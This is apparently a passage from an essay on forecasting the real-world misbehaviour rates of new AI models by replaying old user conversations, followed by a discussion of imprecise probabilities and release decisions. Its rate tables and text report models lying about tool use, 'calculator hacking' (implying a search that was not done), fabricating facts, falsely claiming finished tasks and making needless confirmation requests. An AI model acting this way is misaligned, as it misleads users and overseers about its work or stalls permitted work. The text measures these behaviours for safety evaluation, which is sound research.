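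Across 60 combinations of model and category, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together, so forecasts that were always exactly three times too high would still have a correlation of 1. But the typical error was fairly small. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

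Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much less accurate. All the rates here are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
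| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. This was about 21 times as common as the simulation had predicted. An estimate that assumed GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 did would have been off by a factor of about three.

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the registered measure was slightly worse. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine.

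Before release, though, the developer has only the forecasts and can't know which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the previous rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five of those cases. In the other three (the last three rows of the table), the simulation forecast an improvement but the behaviour became more common, so a developer who relied on those forecasts would have expected a safer model than the one it released.

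### Changed inputs or an unfaithful test environment?

A forecast can be wrong because users send different inputs to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two with a pair of comparisons:

- **Environment:** they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real replies. The inputs are the same, so any systematic difference comes from the simulation.
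- **Inputs:** they ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own. The simulation is the same, so any systematic difference comes from the conversations.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been the factor of about 2.5 mentioned earlier. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this difference.

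This gives some support to the assumption that old inputs resemble new ones, at least over a few months, but the inputs were compared inside the faulty simulation. If the simulation suppressed a behaviour, as it seems to have done with calculator hacking, changing the conversations would have had little visible effect, even if the change mattered in real use. Repeating both comparisons with the corrected software would show whether the factor of 2.5 still holds.

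### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used the results to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

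*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. The correlation between the WildChat rates and the production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The WildChat conversations were older than calculator hacking but could still reveal it, and GPT-5.1 showed the behaviour on them about as often as in real use.

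Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the other categories. Their average error across all kinds of misalignment is only 3.6-fold, and most of those kinds are in this group, so a few very large errors probably explain much of the difference. WildChat provides little evidence about such behaviour, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

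### New uses and rarer failures

Deployment simulation uses real requests in users' own words, and the simulated conversations hardly look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. The study therefore avoids several of the breaks described above, and it tests for change over a few months by comparing one model's conversations with those of the next model. But old conversations don't include uses that only became possible later. If a new model can run a laboratory instrument and the old one couldn't, the sample will include no requests to run one.

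The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Attackers who adapt to the new model are harder to anticipate, because their prompts may not appear in the old traffic. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other companies' software, so its forecasts may not apply to them.

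Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader never detects a certain kind of failure, both measured rates of that failure will be zero and the forecast will look perfect.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

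An audit can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they are common enough. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times. They found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they can rule out only those that occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies.

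## Should ignorance be stated as a range or as one number when a decision is due?

Suppose none of those problems arise. A developer draws 1,000 tests at random from real use, the grader makes no mistakes, and the model passes them all. The developer still has to decide whether to release it. Each input will bring in €0.70 and each failure will cost €1,000, so the expected profit on 1,000 inputs is

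€700 − €1,000,000 × p,

where p is the failure rate. Release makes money if p is below 0.0007 and loses money if it is above.

The developer doesn't know p. But every failure costs the same, so the expected profit depends only on the average of p given the test results, which is also the chance that the next input fails. Here are the results for two common priors and for Walley's set of priors with s = 1:

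| Starting point | Chance that the next input fails | Expected profit per 1,000 inputs | Clean passes needed to favour release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.0010 | −€298 | 1,427 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.0005 | +€200 | 714 |
| Walley's set, s = 1 | 0 to 0.0010 | −€299 to +€700 | 1,428 |

The uniform prior says no, the Jeffreys prior says yes, and the range leaves the question open until the model has passed about 1,430 tests. (Even under the uniform prior, there is a 50.4% chance that p is below 0.0007. Release loses money on average because a high failure rate can cost far more than the €700 that a perfect model would earn.)

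### Three rules for deciding with a range

An assessor with a range needs a rule for turning it into a choice. To see how the rules differ, suppose the developer could also release the model to half of its users. Running the old and new systems side by side would cost an extra €50 per 1,000 inputs.

| Option | Expected profit if the chance of failure is 0 | Expected profit if it is 0.0010 |
|---|---|---|
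| Release to everyone | +€700 | −€299 |
| Release to half | +€300 | −€200 |
| Don't release | €0 | €0 |

*Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case, which here is not releasing.

*Maximality* rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected profit under every distribution in the set. It keeps all three options. Releasing to half beats not releasing if the chance of failure is below 0.0006, and beats releasing to everyone if the chance is above 0.0008.

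*E-admissibility* keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Releasing to everyone is best when the failure rate is below 0.0007, and not releasing is best when it is above that, so releasing to half is never best and is excluded. After 1,428 passes, all three rules lead to releasing to everyone.

Maximin always gives an answer, but it does so by ignoring everything except the worst case. In this decision, the developer acts as if the most pessimistic prior were correct, and that prior gives almost the same number as the uniform one. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example where maximin picks an option that is never best. A coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and the options include these four:

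- 4 if heads, nothing if tails;
- nothing if heads, 4 if tails;
- 3 if heads, 2 if tails;
- 2.35 either way.

Maximin picks the sure gain of 2.35 because the other three options have worst-case expected gains of 1.12, 1.20 and 2.28. But whatever the coin's true probability, at least one of those three has an expected gain of 2.4 or more, so E-admissibility rejects the sure gain. Maximality still allows it.

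The two more permissive rules have the advantage of leaving fewer options open as the set of distributions shrinks, whereas maximin, as Troffaes points out, usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance. But the permissive rules may not settle the decision. With 1,000 passes, E-admissibility rules out the compromise and leaves the developer to choose between the two extremes. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended this rule, allowed people to add further criteria based on their values. A cautious developer could compare the remaining options by their worst cases, and would then hold the model back.

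### The case for one number

A developer who states the failure rate as a range still has to decide whether to release the model. Staying undecided usually means not releasing it, so a range can lead to that outcome without anyone having argued for it.

A developer who can't choose between two priors can also put a prior on the priors. Suppose the uniform and Jeffreys priors each start with a weight of 50%. The chance of 1,000 passes in a row was 0.1% under the uniform prior and 1.8% under the Jeffreys prior. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the Jeffreys prior rises to about 95%, and the combined chance of failure is 0.00053, which favours release. The answer would be the opposite only if the uniform prior had started with a weight of more than 92%.

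The combination is another prior for p, so someone could ask why it uses 50%, or why it uses these two candidates. But the calculation uses the test results to reweight the two priors, which Walley's set doesn't do. The most pessimistic priors in that set still determine the top of the range after 1,000 passes, even though they gave a clean run almost no chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions a possible remedy, which is to drop priors that made the evidence extremely improbable. Whether this settles the decision depends on the cutoff. If the developer drops every prior that gave the clean run less than a 1% chance, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.00056, and release is the better choice. With a cutoff of 0.1%, the range is 0 to 0.00079, and the decision is still open.

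### Elga's pair of bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80%. They will get two offers, one immediately after the other, and they know this in advance:

- Bet A: lose $10 if it rains, win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: win $15 if it rains, lose $10 if it doesn't.

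Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. With any single probability of rain, the expected values of the two bets add up to $5, so at least one bet is worth taking. With the range, however, Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility both allow the person to refuse each bet as it is offered, and so give up the guaranteed $5. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational for someone who cares only about money and whose opinion about the rain doesn't change between the offers.

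He considers several ways to repair the rules. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%, which makes a ticket that pays $100 if it rains worth exactly $45. Anyone who objected to an exact probability should object to that exact value too. His complaint applies to the release decision, because the midpoint of the developer's range is exactly the answer from the Jeffreys prior.

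Another repair is to let actions narrow the range. Refusing Bet A would commit the person to a probability of at least 60%, so they would then accept Bet B. But by the same rule, putting on a raincoat should make someone more confident that it will rain. A third repair is to make a plan when refusing Bet A and stick to it. Elga replies that Bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not Bet A came first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat Bet B differently.

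Elga (2012) acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument fails against maximin. Someone who uses maximin can foresee that if they take Bet A, they will also take Bet B, because that turns a possible loss into a sure $5. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and get nothing. So they take both.

Other critics reject Elga's premise. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can choose rationally. Sarah Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), arguing that our intuitions about such sequences are evidence for imprecise probabilities.

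This problem affects developers, but they can manage it. If a developer treats both offers as one decision, refusing both is worse than accepting both under every distribution, so all three rules exclude it. Elga objects to plans because nothing holds the person to them later, but a company can write its plan down and make someone responsible for enforcing it.

### Can a range be scored for accuracy?

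Another argument for single numbers is that we know how to reward people for reporting them honestly. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability of failure is q but reports x should expect a score (x − q)² higher than if they reported q. Only reporting q gives the best expected score, and scores with this property are called *strictly proper*.

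Strictly proper scoring rules are hard to extend from single probabilities to ranges. If a range gets the score of its most accurate member, everyone should report 0 to 1. If it gets the score of its least accurate member, any single number inside the range scores at least as well whatever happens, so nobody has a reason to report a range. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise probabilities.

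The philosopher James Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and also that they should often be imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use the theorem to argue that he can't keep both positions.

There are ways to get honest ranges without such a score. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary strictly proper score and examines which single forecasts an assessor would find acceptable. Suppose the assessor's set contains only the chances 0.0005 and 0.0010. Under E-admissibility, only those two forecasts are acceptable, so they reveal the set exactly. Under maximality, every number between them is acceptable too. Under maximin with the Brier score, only 0.0010 is acceptable, so the assessor's answer doesn't reveal that the set also contains 0.0005.

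Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, give the person who will use the forecast a role in scoring it. Suppose an outside assessor reports a range to a developer who will act on its upper end. The lower end then doesn't affect the score, so an assessor who knows this has no incentive to report it honestly. But if the developer decides at random after the report whether to score the upper or the lower end, both matter. Singh and colleagues prove that randomizing the rule in this way can make the score strictly proper. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the assessor no longer has to resolve their own indecision and instead evaluates each possible report by the same rules that the developer might use.

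### When learning widens a range

More evidence usually narrows a range, but it can also widen it, which is called *dilation*. The philosopher Roger White described a puzzle in which the range widens whatever the person learns. White knows whether a statement X is true, and you know nothing about it. He writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. He then covers the heads and tails markings, tosses the coin, and shows you that it has landed with "X" facing up. What is the probability that it landed heads?

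Before the toss, the probability of heads was 1/2. The coin then landed with "X" showing. If X is true, "X" is on the heads side, so the coin landed heads. If X is false, "X" is on the tails side, so the coin landed tails. "X" was equally likely to come up in both cases, so seeing it doesn't change your probability that X is true. If that probability is x, the probability of heads is now also x. You know nothing about X, so x can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can the probability of heads. If "not X" had come up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1.

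White objects that seeing whether the coin landed with X or not-X face up seems irrelevant to whether it landed heads, since you have no idea whether X is true. He also appeals to the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that your current beliefs should match the beliefs you expect to have later. You know that your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side comes up, so by this principle it should be 0 to 1 already.

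One reply is that the evidence is irrelevant only if x is exactly 1/2. Someone confident of X should take seeing "X" as strong evidence for heads, and someone who doubts X should take it as evidence for tails, so if you can't rule out either opinion, you can't rule out either conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that every distribution in the set obeys the Reflection Principle, and that seeing "X" would leave you with a different set than seeing "not X", even though both sets give heads a range of 0 to 1. But Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with the principle leads to inconsistent beliefs, so defenders of the account must either find a good reason to reject the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

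*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) traces dilation to a relationship that the model leaves unspecified. In one example, a fair coin toss decides which of two patients gets treatment I and which gets treatment II. Before the assignment, each patient has a 1/2 chance of improving more than the other. Once we know who got which treatment, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, because the model doesn't specify how the treatments compare.

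The same thing can happen in testing. In an earlier example, Ruth tossed a coin to decide which of two unfamiliar inputs, A and B, to run first. If exactly one of them fails, the chance that the first input fails is 1/2. When she sees that the first input is A, her range for that chance becomes 0 to 1.

Dilation also shows why maximin can require someone to pay to avoid information, as Elga mentions. Suppose that before White's toss you can take a bet that wins €12 on heads and loses €10 on tails. It is worth €1 on average, so you accept. If you first see which side came up, the worst case is a certain loss of €10, so you refuse. Someone who uses maximin and foresees this should pay up to €1 not to look. Similarly, a developer who followed the rule strictly in testing could have to leave a free test result unread.

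### What one number leaves out

The main argument for ranges is that a belief should show how much evidence supports it. Elga quotes Walley and Joyce as defenders of this view and illustrates its appeal with an example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be odd to insist that the next object has exactly a 54% chance of being toothpaste.

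Two models each have a 0.0010 chance of failing on the next input. The first passed all 1,000 of its tests, and the assessor used a uniform prior. The second failed 1,000 of a million tests. With s = 1, Walley's range is 0 to 0.0010 for the first model and 0.001000 to 0.001001 for the second. The second model is not worth releasing at the developer's prices, but the first might turn out to be a good product.

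A Bayesian with one prior can also recognize this difference if they keep the whole distribution for p and not just its average. Under the uniform prior, more testing can be worthwhile even though releasing the model today is not. Suppose the developer runs 2,000 more tests and releases the model only if it passes them all. The chance that it passes is about 33%, and the expected profit would then be €367 per 1,000 inputs, so the plan is worth about €122 per 1,000 inputs before the cost of the tests.

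For the first model, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give opposite answers, so the decision depends on which default the analyst used. A report that gives only "0.0010" or "0.0005" doesn't show this. For the second model, the two priors agree almost exactly.

Ranges can also explain choices that no single probability can. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse. Both choices follow from maximin, because the worst-case chances are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". Part of the dispute is whether such choices are rational or just common.

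Using a range still leaves the developer with some arbitrary choices. For example, setting s to 2 instead of 1 doubles the number of passes needed, from 1,428 to 2,856. The width of the range is also an unreliable measure of how much evidence there is. It can grow as evidence arrives, as in White's puzzle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it can be wide because two good witnesses disagree.

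For the release decision, the range is most useful before anyone has to choose. It shows that 1,000 passes don't settle the decision but that, with s = 1, 428 more would. Even the most pessimistic prior in the set gives a 70% chance that all 428 will pass. If one fails, the range becomes 0.0007 to 0.0014, and release will at best break even. If the developer can't wait for those tests, someone has to choose a prior or a decision rule. The release record should then include that choice and the fact that the other common prior would have reversed the decision.
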